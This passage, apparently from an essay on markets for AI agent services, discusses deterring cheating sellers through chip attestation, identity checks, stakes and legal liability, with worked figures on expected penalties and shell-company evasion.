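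Determined attackers may also be able to copy a chip's key, since researchers have extracted such keys from commercial processors. A ban on one key would cover every copy of it, unless the manufacturer, to protect its customers' privacy, hides which chip signed a message.

Chips are more useful for detecting faults than for identifying owners. An attestation from the chip can show that the seller ran the promised program on the buyer's input, much as Filecoin's tests show that a provider stores the promised copies. Better detection lowers the stake needed to deter cheating, whoever owns the machine.

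### When buyers can sue

A verifier can instead tie an agent's key to a passport or a registered company. To protect honest sellers, it can keep the owner's name secret until the market proves a fault. But companies are cheap to form in many places, so the market must find out who controls each one and keep its records by person. Owners can respond by hiring somebody to appear as the director, which is the same problem Idena has with its picture puzzles.

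A real name also makes a much larger penalty possible. Suppose a seller charges 100 for an invented answer and the buyer loses 50,000 as a result. Slashing can take 160 from the seller, but a court can order the seller to pay for the whole loss. Prosecutors can also bring fraud charges, and prison is a threat even to someone with no money. The law is a less certain deterrent for errors the owner didn't intend, because whether an owner must pay for an agent's mistake can depend on the country, the contract and how careful the owner was.

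Lawsuits are too slow and expensive for small faults. If suing costs 2,000, no buyer will sue over an answer that cost 100. A cheat could defraud 1,000 buyers of 100 each without being sued, unless the market or a lawyer sued on behalf of them all. Stakes are better suited to small faults that a program can prove, and liability to large losses or long series of small ones.

Liability can replace part of the stake. In the running example, a caught cheat must expect to lose 160. If buyers have a 25% chance of collecting damages of 400 from it, the cheat expects to lose 100 in court, and a stake of 60 covers the rest. If they have no chance of collecting, the stake has to be the full 160.

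That chance depends heavily on where the seller is. A buyer who wins a case in one country usually needs a court in the seller's country to enforce the judgment, which can cost more than the claim is worth. Ohlhaver and colleagues found no legal disputes over the large Idena pools. They noted that the known operators were in Russia, Indonesia and Egypt, and considered the rule of law weak in those countries. Dishonest sellers can choose to operate from such places.

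Shell companies weaken liability even within one country. Owners are not normally liable for a company's debts, so an owner can run an agent through a company that holds almost nothing, let the company fail after a judgment and form another. Courts can sometimes make owners pay if they used a company as a front for fraud, but such cases are slow and uncertain. The market could require each company to hold enough money to pay its victims, which amounts to requiring a stake. It could also require the owner to guarantee the company's debts personally, which puts the owner's other property at risk if buyers can find it and a court will seize it.
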